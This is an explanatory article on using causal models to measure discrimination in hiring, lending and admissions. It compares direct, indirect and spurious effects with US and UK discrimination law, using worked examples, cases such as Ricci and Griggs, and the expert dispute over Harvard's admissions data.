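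The invented employer fails this test, but its records don't show by how much. A B applicant without a certificate has a 10% chance of being hired. Under the equations above, three in seven such applicants would have had a certificate if they had been members of A, and their average chance would have been 20% + 30% × 3/7 = 33%. Other equations fit the table equally well. At the opposite extreme, six in seven would have had a certificate, and the average chance would have been 46%. As with the probability of necessity, records of more applicants would not narrow this range. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that, in general, if there are mediators, the analyst cannot calculate the quantity from even perfect records and a correct graph without also knowing the equations.

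They also object that opposite effects can cancel out. In their example, women at a company perform better than men, but a biased executive pays men more than women for the same performance. The two effects are equally large, so every woman earns what she would have earned as a man, and the pay is counterfactually fair even though the executive discriminates. This is a serious weakness if the aim is to detect unequal treatment, because women's better performance would hide it. It matters less to someone who only wants to know whether a woman would be better off overall as a man.

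### The standard fairness model

The examples so far have assumed no confounding. Plečko and Bareinboim's standard fairness model is a template for cases with confounding. The analyst sorts all variables into four sets: the protected characteristic, the outcome, the mediators that the characteristic may influence, and the confounders that it does not influence but may be associated with. Confounders may affect both the mediators and the outcome. The analyst doesn't have to decide how the variables within a set affect each other, and Plečko and Bareinboim prove that leaving those relationships unspecified loses nothing for group averages.

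Suppose the invented employer also prefers applicants over 30. They make up 80% of group A and 40% of group B, at each certificate level, and being over 30 adds 10 points to anyone's chances. Belonging to B then costs only 6 points, and the hiring table stays the same. Age is a confounder here, since belonging to A doesn't make anyone older. The gap of 19 points now has three parts:

| B applicants | Hiring rate | Change |
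|---|---|---|
| As they are | 19% | |
| Treated as members of A | 25% | 6 points, direct |
| Also given A's certificates | 34% | 9 points, indirect |
| Also given A's ages | 38% | 4 points, spurious |

As a formula, with both conditional probabilities in the first two lines referring to the actual members of B:

- Direct: P(H(A, C(B)) | B) − P(H(B) | B)
- Indirect: P(H(A) | B) − P(H(A, C(B)) | B)
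- Spurious: P(H(A) | A) − P(H(A) | B)

The sum is P(H(A) | A) − P(H(B) | B), which is the total gap. (Plečko and Bareinboim define the last two with the opposite sign and subtract them.)

Calling part of a gap between groups "spurious" means only that group membership did not cause it. Binkyte and colleagues conclude that this part should not count as discrimination. Plečko and Bareinboim disagree, and give the example of a lender that rejects applicants by location in a city where location and race are associated. The policy excludes more members of one race even if neither race nor location causes the other. Their view fits disparate impact claims better, because those claims concern the effects of a practice, not why the groups differ.

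They then add a "business necessity set" of variables that the decision-maker may use even if they widen the gap. The analyst treats a nonzero direct effect as evidence of disparate treatment. A nonzero indirect effect counts as evidence of disparate impact unless the mediators are in the set, and so does a nonzero spurious effect unless the confounders are in it. If the invented employer can justify the certificate but not the preference for older applicants, the 6 direct and 4 spurious points still count as evidence of discrimination. Someone has to decide what belongs in the set before running the tests, because the model doesn't determine it. The resulting labels also may not match the legal categories.

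Grouping variables into sets can be too crude. Plečko and Bareinboim apply the method to COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. In data from Broward County, Florida, the program was 9 percentage points more likely to rate non-white people as high-risk. They attribute about 5 points of this gap to the indirect effect, through criminal records and current charges, and about 4 to the spurious effect, through age and gender. They then imagine a judge who allows the program to use age, earlier offences and the current charge, but not gender or juvenile offences. Each set then contains both permitted and forbidden variables, so the analyst has to return to measuring effects along particular paths.

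*Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2023) marks each path as permitted or forbidden and limits the effect even along permitted paths. The effect of a protected characteristic on a prediction should be zero along a forbidden path and, along a permitted one, equal to its effect on the actual outcome being predicted. Suppose an employer scores applicants by their predicted chance of doing the job well, and the difference in certificates produces a 4-point gap in actual success at work. A 9-point gap in scores through the certificate would then be too large, even though the employer may use certificates. This improves on a simple yes or no, but it requires a fair measure of success, and an employer's own ratings may reflect the bias that the analyst is looking for.

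An employer could also try to avoid this analysis by adjusting its software until the total gap disappears. Plečko and Bareinboim tested three common methods for doing this on the COMPAS data. All three greatly reduced the total gap, but direct, indirect and spurious effects of opposite sign could remain. They also prove that, for a broad class of simple models, setting the total gap to zero almost never sets all three effects to zero.

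### Testing a program applicant by applicant

Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models*, use no averages. They imagine a regulator who has to certify a bank's lending software. The bank can keep the software's internal workings secret, but it must disclose every input and how it obtains each one, and let the regulator run the program. The bank can also ask the regulator to treat some inputs, such as salary, as "allowed" even though they are associated with a protected characteristic. It would have to justify this much as an employer proves business necessity.

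The software is fair if changing an applicant's protected characteristics never changes the decision while the allowed inputs stay fixed. Any other input that the bank calculates from those characteristics changes with them. The software must meet this condition for every applicant, so a start-up that favours young men and older women would fail.

Such a strict test is possible because the regulator can run the program again with different inputs, which nobody can do with a manager. Checking one real applicant takes only a few runs, so the regulator can test a sample or investigate a single complaint. It cannot check every conceivable applicant, since 1,000 yes-or-no inputs have 2^1000 combinations.

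However, the bank's program contains no model of society. Suppose the bank learns from social media which religious holidays an applicant celebrates. Changing "religion" on the application form does not change the applicant's old posts, so software that penalises people for celebrating a particular holiday would pass a test that changes only that field. A model of society would include an arrow from religion to holidays.

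Chockler and Halpern therefore add a separate test for proxies. Among people with the same allowed inputs, the other inputs must not make it noticeably easier to guess a protected characteristic. The regulator has to test inputs in combination. For example, women and men may be equally likely to own pets, but if pet ownership goes with a high salary only among men, pets and salary together help to reveal gender. The regulator also has to check how the bank processes its data. A bank allowed to use salary could round a salary of 87,325 to 87,320 for men and 87,321 for women, hiding gender in the last digit.

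The proxy test measures what the inputs reveal without measuring how the program uses them, so a bank could fail because of an input that hardly affects its loans. A bank could also pass because its methods for finding patterns are better than the regulator's, a problem that Chockler and Halpern acknowledge is still open.

A system that counts as fair can count as unfair once an input is allowed. In one example, all men have high salaries and high impulsivity scores, and all women have low salaries and low scores. The bank approves anyone with a high salary or a low score, so everyone gets a loan and gender makes no difference. Once salary is an allowed input, the regulator holds a woman's low salary fixed and changes her gender. This raises her impulsivity score, so the bank rejects her. The bank's program favours women over men with the same salary, but the men's higher salaries had hidden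 this. With no allowed inputs, the test has the same weakness as counterfactual fairness, because effects along different paths can cancel out.

### What an analyst has to assume

For a human decision-maker, the analyst has only records, and nobody in them is a member of A to the employer and a member of B in every other respect. Under the standard fairness model, the direct effect is nevertheless equal to something that the records do contain:

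Σ [P(H | A, *z*, *c*) − P(H | B, *z*, *c*)] × P(*c* | B, *z*) × P(*z* | B)

The analyst compares A and B applicants who have the same confounders *z* and mediators *c*, then averages the differences, weighting each by how common that combination of *z* and *c* is in group B. In the original hiring table, this is 10 × 0.3 + 10 × 0.7 = 10 points. The result is the direct effect only if the graph is right, the data include all relevant confounders, the groups overlap and the measurements are accurate.

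The graph determines what each number means. If "group" were a political belief that people often adopt while studying for the certificate, the certificate would be a confounder, not a mediator. The 9 points would then be spurious instead of indirect, even though every figure in the table would be the same.

Unmeasured confounding can affect the split even if nothing confounds group itself. Binkyte and colleagues discuss women who apply for technical courses despite social pressure, and who may therefore be more motivated than the average male applicant. The certificate could raise a similar problem. Suppose only the most able 30% of group B get one, compared with the most able 60% of group A. Half of A's certificate holders are then in the top 30% of their group. If the employer hires 70% of that half and 30% of the other half, it hires 50% of A's certificate holders overall, as in the table.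 It hires 40% of B's certificate holders, who are all in the top 30% of their group. The gap between A and B is therefore 10 points among all certificate holders, but 30 points among applicants of the same rank.

Overlap means that both groups have members with every combination of characteristics that the analyst compares. If every A applicant had a certificate, nobody could tell from the records how the employer would have treated an A applicant without one. In a small sample, such a gap may be due to chance, and statistical methods can help to fill it. Binkyte and colleagues give a more troubling example, in which long-term discrimination and poverty have kept some ethnic groups out of Harvard entirely. They suggest that the employer should then reconsider whether the job requires a Harvard degree.

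Errors in the records can make a direct effect appear where none exists. Suppose an employer ignores group and hires 50% of applicants with certificates and 20% of those without. In group A, 60% of applicants have certificates, compared with 30% in group B, but the records are wrong about this for one applicant in five. Among applicants recorded as having a certificate, a larger share of the B applicants don't have one, so B applicants are hired less often. The formula then gives a direct effect of about 6 percentage points, although the true figure is zero.

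Causal models also assume that treating one person differently does not affect anyone else. But raising B's hiring rate from 19% to 29% means hiring 100 more B applicants, and if the number of vacancies is fixed, fewer A applicants can be hired. The models further assume that group membership has a consistent meaning. Binkyte and colleagues mention an employer that discriminates only against women with a certain level of femininity, and Price Waterhouse's complaints about Ann Hopkins were also about a particular kind of woman. An average effect of "being female" would describe such an employer poorly.

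### Can the data confirm the graph?

Records can contradict a graph but can't fully confirm it. A graph's missing arrows imply patterns that can be checked against the records. If group affects hiring only through the certificate, A and B applicants with the same certificate status should have equal hiring rates, apart from chance. The invented employer's rates are 50% and 40%, so that graph is wrong. But the rates don't show whether the graph needs an arrow from group to hiring or an unrecorded factor such as experience. A graph with an arrow between every pair of variables fits any table.

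Binkyte and colleagues suggest starting with causal discovery algorithms, which can rule out some graphs. The PC algorithm, for example, removes the link between two variables if they are unrelated once some of the others are held fixed. It then uses the pattern of remaining links to work out the direction of some arrows.

Data leave the direction of many arrows undetermined. If group affects the certificate and the certificate affects hiring, group and hiring are unrelated among people with the same certificate status. The same would be true if both arrows were reversed, or if the certificate affected both group and hiring. In this example, common sense settles the direction, because being hired can't change someone's past. Common sense is less help with income and address, because either could influence the other.

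The PC algorithm also assumes that every common cause is in the data. Other algorithms relax this assumption but leave more arrows undecided. An algorithm may remove a real link if there are too few applicants to detect it.

The algorithm also assumes that effects don't cancel exactly. At the company where women perform better but earn less for the same performance, the two effects cancel, so gender and pay are unrelated overall. The algorithm would remove the arrow from gender to pay, which represents the discrimination, and then infer from the remaining pattern that pay affects performance.

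Discovery algorithms are most useful for checking a graph that experts have drawn from knowledge of how the employer makes decisions. If the experts left out an arrow and the algorithm finds a strong association between the two variables, the experts need to explain the omission. An algorithm's failure to find an arrow is much weaker evidence, and an employer should not be able to show that it ignored race or sex with that evidence alone.

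## Where do the formal definitions differ from the law?

Researchers who use causal models often equate a direct effect of a protected characteristic with disparate treatment and an indirect effect with disparate impact. *A Systems Thinking Approach to Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) does so explicitly and extends the equivalence to direct and indirect discrimination in the EU. The equivalence works in simple cases, but an expert who relies on it in court may measure the wrong thing.

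### The case for the equation

Plečko and Bareinboim start from the wording of the law. Under one common formulation, disparate treatment depends on whether "a similarly situated person who is not a member of the protected class" would have been treated the same way. A direct effect is much the same comparison, because it measures how the outcome would change if an applicant belonged to a different group but were otherwise identical. Disparate impact involves a neutral practice, so the difference in outcomes between groups must arise through something other than the protected characteristic itself, such as a certificate or an address.

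The equation also gives engineers and lawyers a common vocabulary, which they need and the total gap doesn't provide. At Plečko and Bareinboim's two imaginary universities, men had the same 14-point advantage, but only one university took gender into account. A lawyer would want to tell those cases apart, and splitting the gap into direct and indirect effects makes that possible.

Formal researchers don't all distinguish disparate treatment from disparate impact in the same way. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) lists direct, indirect and path-specific effects all under disparate treatment. In *Correspondences between Privacy and Nondiscrimination*, Datta, Sen and Tschantz (2018) treat disparate treatment as causal and disparate impact as an association, meaning only that the groups get different results. They acknowledge that the legal tests are more complex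 and that their definitions leave out motive.

### A direct effect does not show intent

Motive is a large omission from the formal definitions. Xiang and Raji (2019), in *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions*, point out that the key question in a disparate treatment case is whether the accused acted with discriminatory intent. The invented employer's 10-point direct effect might come from a manager who dislikes group B or, if the analyst has no addresses, from a penalty for living in a certain district.

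Software arguably removes most of this problem. *Conscientious Classification* (d'Alessandro, O'Neil and LaGatta, 2019) notes that an auditor who knows all of a program's inputs can change only the protected characteristic and see whether the output changes. When the auditor has only past records, unobserved differences between people make a treatment claim "much harder to satisfy".

Case law supports this reply when a program openly uses the characteristic. In *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), a city department made women pay almost 15% more than men towards their pensions because women live longer on average. The Supreme Court found a violation of Title VII because the plan treated each woman according to her sex, even though the department wasn't hostile to women and its statistics were accurate. An employer that knowingly uses a program with sex as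 an input is in a similar position, so proving a direct effect establishes most of the plaintiff's case.

The reply is weaker if a program works out people's sex from other data. In *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias*, Xiang writes that Amazon once developed recruiting software that learned to distinguish between applicants along gendered lines, although the company had not told it that gender was relevant. This could happen without anyone at the company intending it. Xiang and Raji doubt whether disparate treatment is a relevant concept for the non-human parts of a system.

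### Disparate treatment without a direct effect

An employer can also discriminate on purpose without producing a direct effect. Suppose an employer uses software that penalises applicants from a district where many members of group B live. The penalty is disparate treatment if a manager added it to keep members of B out, but at most disparate impact if the manager added it because employees from that district often arrived late. The software, the causal graph and every effect an analyst could calculate are the same in both cases.

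Governments have used geography to discriminate by race. In 1957 Alabama changed the boundaries of the city of Tuskegee from a square to a 28-sided figure, which removed nearly all of its 400 or so Black voters and no white ones. The statute mentioned only geography. In *Gomillion v. Lightfoot* (1960), the Supreme Court held that the change would be unconstitutional if these facts were proved. d'Alessandro and colleagues call redlining, the refusal of loans by postal code, a classic example of disparate impact. That is right only if the lender chose the areas for reasons other than who lived there.

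A defender of the equation could add the motive to the model by treating the penalty as a variable with its own causes. The analyst would then ask whether the manager would have adopted the penalty if B applicants had lived elsewhere, which is the right counterfactual question. But the manager adopted the penalty only once, so records of thousands of applicants provide very little evidence of why. A court would learn more from emails, the timing of the decision, or a weak explanation for it.

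British law on direct discrimination can conflict with the formal definition of a direct effect, even though both ignore motive. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council*, free swimming depended on whether a person had reached state pension age. If pension age is treated as a mediator, the whole effect of sex is indirect, but the House of Lords found direct discrimination because the pension age itself differed by sex. An analyst could avoid this conflict by treating pension age and sex as one variable, but would first have to know that the law regards them as equivalent.

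### In an impact case, the cause is the practice

Equating indirect effects with disparate impact is a more serious error, because an indirect effect begins with the protected characteristic, while a disparate impact claim depends on what the employer's practice caused.

Suppose A and B are religions, and the region where people grow up influences which religion they belong to. Only the north has a college that prepares students for the certificate, so region also influences who gets one. Religion has no influence on who gets the certificate.

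| Region | Applicants from A | Applicants from B | Share with certificate, in either group |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 800 | 200 | 70% |
| South | 200 | 800 | 20% |

Group A then has 560 + 40 = 600 certificate holders and group B has 140 + 160 = 300, as before. If the employer ignores region and otherwise behaves as it did, the hiring table is also the same, with 38% of A applicants and 19% of B applicants getting jobs.

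In the original version, 9 of the 19 points were an indirect effect, because belonging to B made people less likely to get a certificate. In this version, changing a person's religion would not change their region or certificate, so the indirect effect is zero and the 9 points are a spurious effect.

The legal claim has not changed. The same 700 members of B lack a certificate, and the employer's preference counts against them as much as before. Removing that preference would again reduce the gap from 19 points to 10. The claimants in *Griggs* did not have to prove that race caused anyone to leave school early, and in *Essop* the UK Supreme Court expressly rejected such a requirement.

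Plečko and Bareinboim have a good reply, because their full framework also treats unjustified spurious effects as evidence of disparate impact. They object to counterfactual fairness partly because it rules out such effects.

This saves the claim but doesn't identify the practice. Suppose the employer also prefers applicants over 30, who are more common in A, and that this accounts for 4 points of the gap. The spurious effect would then be 13 points, combining two practices that a claimant normally has to challenge separately. A better measure changes the practice and compares the groups as they are:

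(gap with the practice) − (gap without the practice) = 19 − 10 = 9 points

The answer is 9 in both versions of the example because it doesn't depend on why fewer members of B have a certificate. Datta and colleagues' definition includes part of this measure, since it compares the groups regardless of what made them different. It omits the causal link to a practice, which the Supreme Court required in *Wards Cove*. Sargeant and Magnusson make a related complaint that researchers often model the causes of the wrong outcome. The calculation still needs an assumption about how the employer would hire without the practice, which the two sides may well dispute.

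### Equal treatment can leave a large gap

An employer that proves its direct effect is zero has answered a disparate treatment claim but not a disparate impact claim. If the invented employer removed the 10-point direct effect by treating B applicants as it treats A applicants, it would hire 29% of B applicants and 38% of A applicants. The ratio is 76%, still below the four-fifths threshold. With 1,000 applicants from each group, the difference is 4.3 standard deviations, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the employer could fill only 570 jobs, equal treatment might mean hiring 24% of B applicants and 33% of A applicants, a ratio of 73%.

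A US regulator nearly confused the two. In 2019 the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed a defence to disparate impact claims about algorithms. Xiang explains that a housing provider could have relied on it if its algorithm predicted something legitimate, such as credit risk, and used neither protected characteristics nor close substitutes for them. The department dropped this defence from the final rule in 2020, saying it was too early to address algorithms more directly.

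### Business necessity is not a label on a path

Whether the remaining 9 points are lawful depends on the employer's justification. In their 2023 paper, Plečko and Bareinboim call business necessity the essence of disparate impact. Their model represents it by marking the certificate as a variable that the employer may use. In court, the employer has to prove that the preference is related to the job, so an analyst who marks the certificate as permitted has assumed what the employer must prove.

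A label also leaves out alternative qualifications. Suppose that 100 A applicants and 300 B applicants have no certificate but have two years of relevant experience, and that they do the job as well as people with the certificate. An employer that accepted either qualification would have 700 qualified applicants from A and 600 from B. If it hired half of the qualified applicants and 20% of everyone else, it would hire 41% of A and 38% of B, a gap of 3 percentage points instead of 9.

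If the employer refused to make this change, a claimant could win even though the certificate predicts performance well. The graph would still have a path from group through qualifications to hiring, and the employer would still have a good reason to use qualifications.

Plečko and Bareinboim's later refinement limits the effect even along permitted paths, which makes it closer to what an employer has to show when it validates a test. But the refinement doesn't compare the test with an alternative that might work equally well.

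Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Enough?*, list objective justification, the European counterpart of business necessity, among ten open problems for developers who want fair algorithms. They regard most of these problems as choices for society rather than technical ones. How strict the justification standard should be is such a choice, but once a legislature or court has set it, many of the remaining questions are factual, such as whether certificate holders do better work.

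Xiang expects software to make the employer's case easier. In one example, a program predicts first-year performance reviews and favors computer science graduates, most of whom are men. The employer can point to data showing that these graduates get better reviews. If a claimant proposes a less biased program, it may predict the reviews less accurately, since the original was designed to predict them as well as possible.

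This probably overstates the claimant's difficulty. Xiang also discusses the "Rashomon effect", in which models that give very different weights to the same information perform about equally well. One of those models may produce a smaller gap. And if managers' reviews are biased against women, predicting them accurately is not good evidence that the program selects the best workers.

### When a correction is itself disparate treatment

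An employer that finds a gap may want to correct it, and some formal definitions of fairness would require the employer to use the protected characteristic to do so. Under the equations for the original example, a B applicant without a certificate would have had a 33% chance of a job if they had been a member of A. Giving them that chance is one way to achieve counterfactual fairness, but an A applicant without a certificate has only a 20% chance.

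That applicant from group A could now bring a disparate treatment claim, since two people without certificates have different chances of being hired because of their group. The direct effect is 13 points in favour of B. The same method would raise B's overall hiring rate to 38%, which is why it appeals to people who want to close the gap.

d'Alessandro and colleagues find that all the correction methods they survey need access to protected characteristics, and call this a paradox for firms and regulators. Title VII also has a specific ban that affects some of these methods. An employer may not adjust scores on employment tests, or use different pass marks, on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. If a court regarded a hiring program's score as the result of a test, adding points for members of B would be unlawful.

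### Ricci's "strong basis in evidence"

*Ricci v. DeStefano* is the leading case on this conflict. New Haven, Connecticut, had given its firefighters written and oral exams for promotion. On the captain exam, 64% of white candidates and 37.5% of Black candidates passed. On the lieutenant exam, the rates were 58.1% and 31.6%. No Black candidate scored high enough for the vacancies then open. The city threw out the results, saying it feared a disparate impact lawsuit. A group of white and Hispanic firefighters then sued.

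The Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters, five to four. It reasoned that the city had rejected the results because the higher-scoring candidates were white, which is disparate treatment unless the employer has a valid defence. An employer can do this to avoid disparate impact only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" to believe it would otherwise be liable.

The pass rates were well below the four-fifths threshold and enough for a prima facie case, but they were not a strong basis in evidence that the city would be liable. It would have been liable only if the examinations were not job related, or if it had refused an equally valid and less discriminatory alternative. One suggestion was to count the oral examination for 70% of the score instead of 40%. The Court saw no evidence that this would be equally valid, and warned that changing the weights could well violate the ban on altering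 scores by race.

An employer therefore needs much of the evidence that a claimant would use against it. A causal analysis showing that the test produced the gap would not be enough without evidence about the test's validity or an alternative.

The U.S. Supreme Court also said that fear of litigation alone could not justify the city's decision. If Black firefighters sued over the exam results, the city could defend itself by showing a strong basis in evidence that discarding the results would have been disparate treatment. Despite this defence, the Second Circuit let a Black firefighter pursue a claim about how the city had weighted the exams in *Briscoe v. City of New Haven* (2011).

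Some researchers have taken *Ricci* to mean that developers can't correct a program for bias once they have trained it. Xiang thinks this reads too much into the case. The firefighters had spent time and money preparing for the examinations, while people whose data train an algorithm usually have not. The Court also did not object to the racially balanced panels the city used to assess candidates, and was more troubled by a change made after the results had shown who would benefit. Even so, Xiang finds it very unclear how the Court would treat a developer who tried to correct bias before anyone had sued.

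### Xiang's proposal

Xiang argues that causal evidence could reconcile correcting bias with the law by distinguishing uses of a protected characteristic that remove its influence from uses that add to it. In one example, a company wants to train a promotion program on its past decisions but finds that managers promoted women less often than men with similar reviews, qualifications and experience. The company builds a model of how managers made promotion decisions about men, applies it to the women's records, and trains the program on the corrected data. Xiang argues that such a method could count as race-neutral or sex-neutral even though the developer used race or sex to make the correction.

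For the invented employer, this means giving past B applicants the hiring rates of A applicants, 50% with a certificate and 20% without. A program trained on the corrected records would apply those rates to everyone without needing to know anyone's group, so no future applicant would have a better or worse chance because of their group. The developer would also have to state the assumptions behind the correction, such as that certificate holders from A and B are otherwise alike, and a court could examine those assumptions.

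This is a good answer to past disparate treatment. But it removes only the direct effect, so the program would still select 38% of A and 29% of B. To close the rest of the gap, the employer would have to favour members of B or change its requirements for everyone.

Title VII makes an employer liable for refusing a suitable alternative, so changing the requirement for everyone looks safer. But a 2026 opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel treats even a neutral change as intentional discrimination if the purpose is to alter the racial balance. The opinion cites *Louisiana v. Callais*, the voting case, and a dissent from the Supreme Court's refusal to hear a dispute about school admissions. Taken literally, this would make it risky to choose an alternative for its smaller disparate impact, which the statute encourages employers to do. But private claimants can still sue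 an employer that leaves the gap alone.

The opinion is less of an obstacle to Xiang's main example, because it allows race-based decisions that remedy "specific instances of past discrimination". Causal evidence that managers had marked down B applicants might help to meet that condition, although a court could find an average effect across many applicants too general. Since Xiang wrote in 2021, the Supreme Court has become more sceptical of race-conscious decisions, notably ending race-conscious university admissions in 2023.

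Britain's Equality Act lets an employer favour a candidate from a disadvantaged or under-represented group as a tie-break between equally qualified people, provided that this is proportionate and the employer has no general policy of doing so. A program that raised every B applicant's score would not meet these conditions.

| Legal element | Nearest formal quantity | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
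| Intent in a disparate treatment case | Direct effect | The decision-maker's motive, and proxies chosen in order to exclude a group |
| But-for cause of one person's rejection | Probability of necessity | Usually an exact value, because hiring rates give only a range |
| Disparity between groups | Total gap | The practice responsible |
| Causation in a disparate impact case | Change in the gap when the practice changes | An agreed account of how the employer would otherwise decide; an indirect effect is no substitute |
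| Business necessity | Set of permitted variables or paths | Proof that the practice is job related, which the employer must supply |
| Less discriminatory alternative | Gap under a different practice | Evidence that the alternative works as well, and that the employer refused it |
| Lawful correction | Counterfactual fairness | Legal permission to use the protected characteristic |

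## Which differences between people may the analysis hold constant?

An analyst who measures a direct effect has to decide which differences between people to hold constant, and most discrimination cases based on statistics depend on that decision. The two experts often have the same records and use similar methods, but the employer's expert includes a variable, such as a manager's rating, that the claimant's expert leaves out. The gap between groups then appears only in the claimant's analysis.

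### One table, two explanations

Suppose the invented employer takes a supervisor's rating into account when it promotes people.

| Employees | Number | Promoted | Promotion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, high rating | 60 | 30 | 50% |
| Group A, low rating | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| **Group A, all** | **100** | **34** | **34%** |
| Group B, high rating | 30 | 15 | 50% |
| Group B, low rating | 70 | 7 | 10% |
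| **Group B, all** | **100** | **22** | **22%** |

A regression that leaves out the rating gives a gap of 12 percentage points, but adding the rating reduces the gap to zero, because employees with the same rating have the same promotion rate in both groups.

If the ratings are accurate, and more members of A do excellent work because they joined with more experience, then zero is the right estimate for a disparate treatment claim. The 12-point figure has omitted variable bias, which arises when a regression leaves out something that affects the outcome and differs between the groups. *Rebuttal Report of David Card, Ph.D* (Card, 2018) gives the example of a firm whose younger employees suspect that it underpays them because of their age. If the firm pays for experience and the regression leaves experience out, it will attribute a pay difference caused by experience to age.

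Now suppose that the two groups do equally good work. Sixty people in each deserve a high rating, but the supervisor gives a low one to half of the 60 in group B. As a result, group B gets 12 fewer promotions. A regression that holds the rating constant compares good workers from B, whom the supervisor marked down, with weaker workers from A, and finds no discrimination. The rating is called a tainted variable, and the error of holding it constant is called included variable bias.

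The table is the same in both cases, so an analyst cannot tell from it which regression is right. The true figure may also lie between the two regressions' estimates. If 45 members of B deserve a high rating and only 30 get one, bias accounts for 6 of the 12 points.

### Tainted variables in pay and promotion cases

A variable is more suspect if the employer controls it. An employer usually has no influence over a degree someone earned before applying, but it decides ratings, ranks and job titles.

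In *James v. Stockham Valves & Fittings Co.* (1977), Black workers at an Alabama manufacturer earned less on average than white workers. The company's expert explained the difference with a regression that held constant, among other things, each worker's skill level and merit rating. The Fifth Circuit was not persuaded, because the measure of skill depended on the jobs people held, and the company had discriminated in assigning jobs. The merit ratings were also supervisors' subjective opinions.

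The employer won in *Ottaviani v. State University of New York at New Paltz* (1989). Women on the faculty wanted to compare salaries without holding academic rank constant, because they believed that the college had also discriminated in deciding ranks. The Second Circuit upheld the trial judge's decision to take rank into account, since the judge had found no persuasive evidence of such discrimination. A claimant who objects to holding a variable constant therefore needs to show more than a possibility that discrimination affected it.

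An expert can look for evidence by making the suspect variable the outcome of a separate regression. For the invented employer, the expert would check whether members of A and B with the same sales figures got the same ratings. But the supervisor may also have decided who got the best customers, which would taint the sales figures too. Eventually the expert needs evidence from outside the regression, such as how the supervisor arrived at the ratings, or a second opinion from someone with no part in the decision.

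### The Harvard data

The fullest public dispute over these questions is *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*. Students for Fair Admissions (SFFA), a group founded by the activist Edward Blum, sued in 2014, claiming among other things that Harvard intentionally discriminated against Asian American applicants in breach of Title VI. Judge Allison Burroughs heard the case without a jury, and her ruling (U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts, 2019) describes the statistics as perhaps the most important evidence.

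Harvard handed over records of about 150,000 domestic applicants to the classes of 2014 to 2019, with hundreds of variables for each. Its admissions officers give every applicant academic, extracurricular, athletic and personal ratings, with 1 the best. The personal rating covers qualities such as likeability, courage and kindness.

*Asian American Discrimination in Harvard Admissions* (Arcidiacono, Kinsler and Ransom, 2022) is a later analysis based on the public court documents. Peter Arcidiacono had been SFFA's expert witness and Josh Kinsler a consultant to it, though SFFA did not fund the article. The analysis concentrates on "typical applicants", a group that excludes recruited athletes, children of alumni (legacies), children of faculty and staff, and people on special lists kept by the dean and director of admissions, such as relatives of donors.

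| Typical applicants | White | Asian American |
|---|---|---|
| Academic rating of 1 or 2 | 45.3% | 60.2% |
| Extracurricular rating of 1 or 2 | 24.4% | 28.2% |
| Athletic rating of 1 or 2 | 12.8% | 4.8% |
| Personal rating of 1 or 2, from admissions officers | 21.3% | 17.6% |
| Personal rating of 1 or 2, from alumni interviewers | 49.9% | 50.3% |
| **Admitted** | **4.9%** | **5.1%** |

Harvard thus admitted typical Asian American applicants at a slightly higher rate than white ones. SFFA argued that the Asian American applicants' qualifications warranted an even higher rate. Among the top tenth of applicants by grades and test scores, Harvard admitted 15.3% of white applicants and 12.7% of Asian American applicants.

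### Two models of the same decisions

Arcidiacono and Harvard's expert witness, the economist Card, both used logistic regression, which predicts the odds of a yes-or-no outcome. In Arcidiacono's preferred model, the coefficient for Asian American men who are not from disadvantaged backgrounds is −0.466, compared with similar white men. If such an applicant has a 10% chance of admission, or odds of 1 to 9, treating him as white multiplies the odds by e^0.466, or about 1.59, and raises his chance to 15%. The penalty is smaller for women.

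The penalty averages 1.02 percentage points across all typical Asian American applicants in the model. Arcidiacono and colleagues estimate that without it, these applicants' admission rate would rise by 19%, from about 5.2% to 6.2%. Over six years, that would have added about 400 offers to the 2,072 that Harvard made to this group.

Card's estimate was also negative, but slight and not statistically significant. In three of the six years it was positive. The ruling lists five differences between the models:

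| Modelling choice | Arcidiacono | Card | Judge's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal rating | Excludes it | Includes it | Consider both versions |
| Recruited athletes, legacies and other special categories | Excludes them | Includes them | Include |
| Six years of applicants | One combined model | A model for each year | A model for each year |
| Parents' occupations, intended career, whether staff interviewed the applicant | Excludes them | Includes them | Include |
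| Effect of race can vary with disadvantage | Yes | No | Yes |

Burroughs found both approaches econometrically defensible. The personal rating mattered most, because removing it from Card's own model was enough to produce a statistically significant penalty.

### Is the personal rating tainted?

Arcidiacono built a separate model of the personal rating. He estimated that typical Asian American applicants had, on average, a 17.8% chance of receiving a 1 or 2, compared with 21.6% if race had made no difference. Card adjusted this model but did not propose an alternative, and Burroughs accepted that a significant gap remained under any reasonable set of controls. The experts disagreed about what the gap meant, and each implicitly assumed a different causal graph.

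Arcidiacono's graph:

- race → admission
- race → personal rating → admission

Card's graph:

- race → admission
- race ↔ background and personal qualities → personal rating → admission

Both graphs contain an arrow from race to admission, because the experts were testing that effect. In Arcidiacono's graph, admissions officers react to race when they give the rating, so a model that includes the rating understates the discrimination. In Card's graph, the double arrow stands for an association that arises outside Harvard. The officers react to things that Harvard may legitimately value, so a model without the rating has omitted variable bias.

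According to *Brief of Economists as Amici Curiae* (Keane, Fang and colleagues, 2019), which supported SFFA, the experts agreed that a model should leave out variables that race itself affects. Card therefore left out Harvard's overall rating, because admissions officers openly considered race when they assigned it.

Card mainly argued that Arcidiacono's model of the personal rating lacked much of what the officers had read, including the applicants' essays and the full text of recommendation letters. When Arcidiacono added information about schools and neighbourhoods, and ratings from teachers, counsellors and alumni, the coefficient for Asian Americans shrank from −0.547 to −0.391. Card inferred that it would shrink further if the model could include the essays.

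He also accused Arcidiacono of inconsistency. Asian American applicants got better academic and extracurricular ratings than the recorded data predicted, which Arcidiacono attributed to unrecorded strengths, but he attributed their worse-than-predicted personal ratings to bias.

This challenge is fair, but Arcidiacono had an answer. Asian American applicants were stronger on the recorded academic and extracurricular measures, so it is reasonable to expect that they were also stronger on unrecorded factors of the same kind. They were about equal to white applicants on the recorded factors that predict the personal rating. Keane and colleagues argue that Asian American applicants would have to be much weaker on the unrecorded factors for those factors to explain the gap in that rating.

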